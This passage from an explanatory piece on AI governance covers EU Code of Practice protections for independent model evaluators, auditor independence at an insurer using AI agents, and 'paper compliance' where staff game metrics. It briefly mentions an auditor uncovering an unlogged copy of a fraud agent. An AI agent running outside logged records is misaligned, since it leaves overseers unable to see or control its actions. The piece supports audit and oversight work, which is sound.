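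The Code of Practice offers some protection for outside testers of models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless they offer a model that is similarly safe. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules, and they normally let evaluators publish within 30 business days.

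The insurer has a smaller version of the same problem, because it pays its auditor. It can reduce the problem by having the board, rather than the managers who run the agents, choose the auditor, and by not hiring anyone who helped design the system. The contract should let the auditor choose the samples, read the original logs and report directly to the board. It can use the same redaction terms as the insurer's agreement with an outside investigator.

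### Paper compliance

An organisation can respond to all these demands by producing documents that nobody uses. Staff may copy last year's risk register, change the date and tick every box. Managers may also improve a metric without improving the work it measures. For example, if reviewers learn that the errors planted to test them always appear on Monday mornings, they can achieve a high detection rate while missing real mistakes on other days.

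Regulators could reasonably stop asking for documents that nobody reads. But without records to compare, an auditor could not have discovered the unlogged copy of the fraud agent, and managers would still believe that 0.9% of claims were wrong. It is better to link each document to a test, as in the evidence file, and drop any that neither a test nor a decision depends on, than simply to ask for fewer. Auditors should also vary their tests and run them unannounced.

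The amount of evidence should depend on the possible harm. A company whose two agents draft an internal newsletter could manage with a one-page map, a named owner and a way to switch the agents off. The home-insurance agents send money to thousands of people, so the insurer has good reason to keep the whole file.
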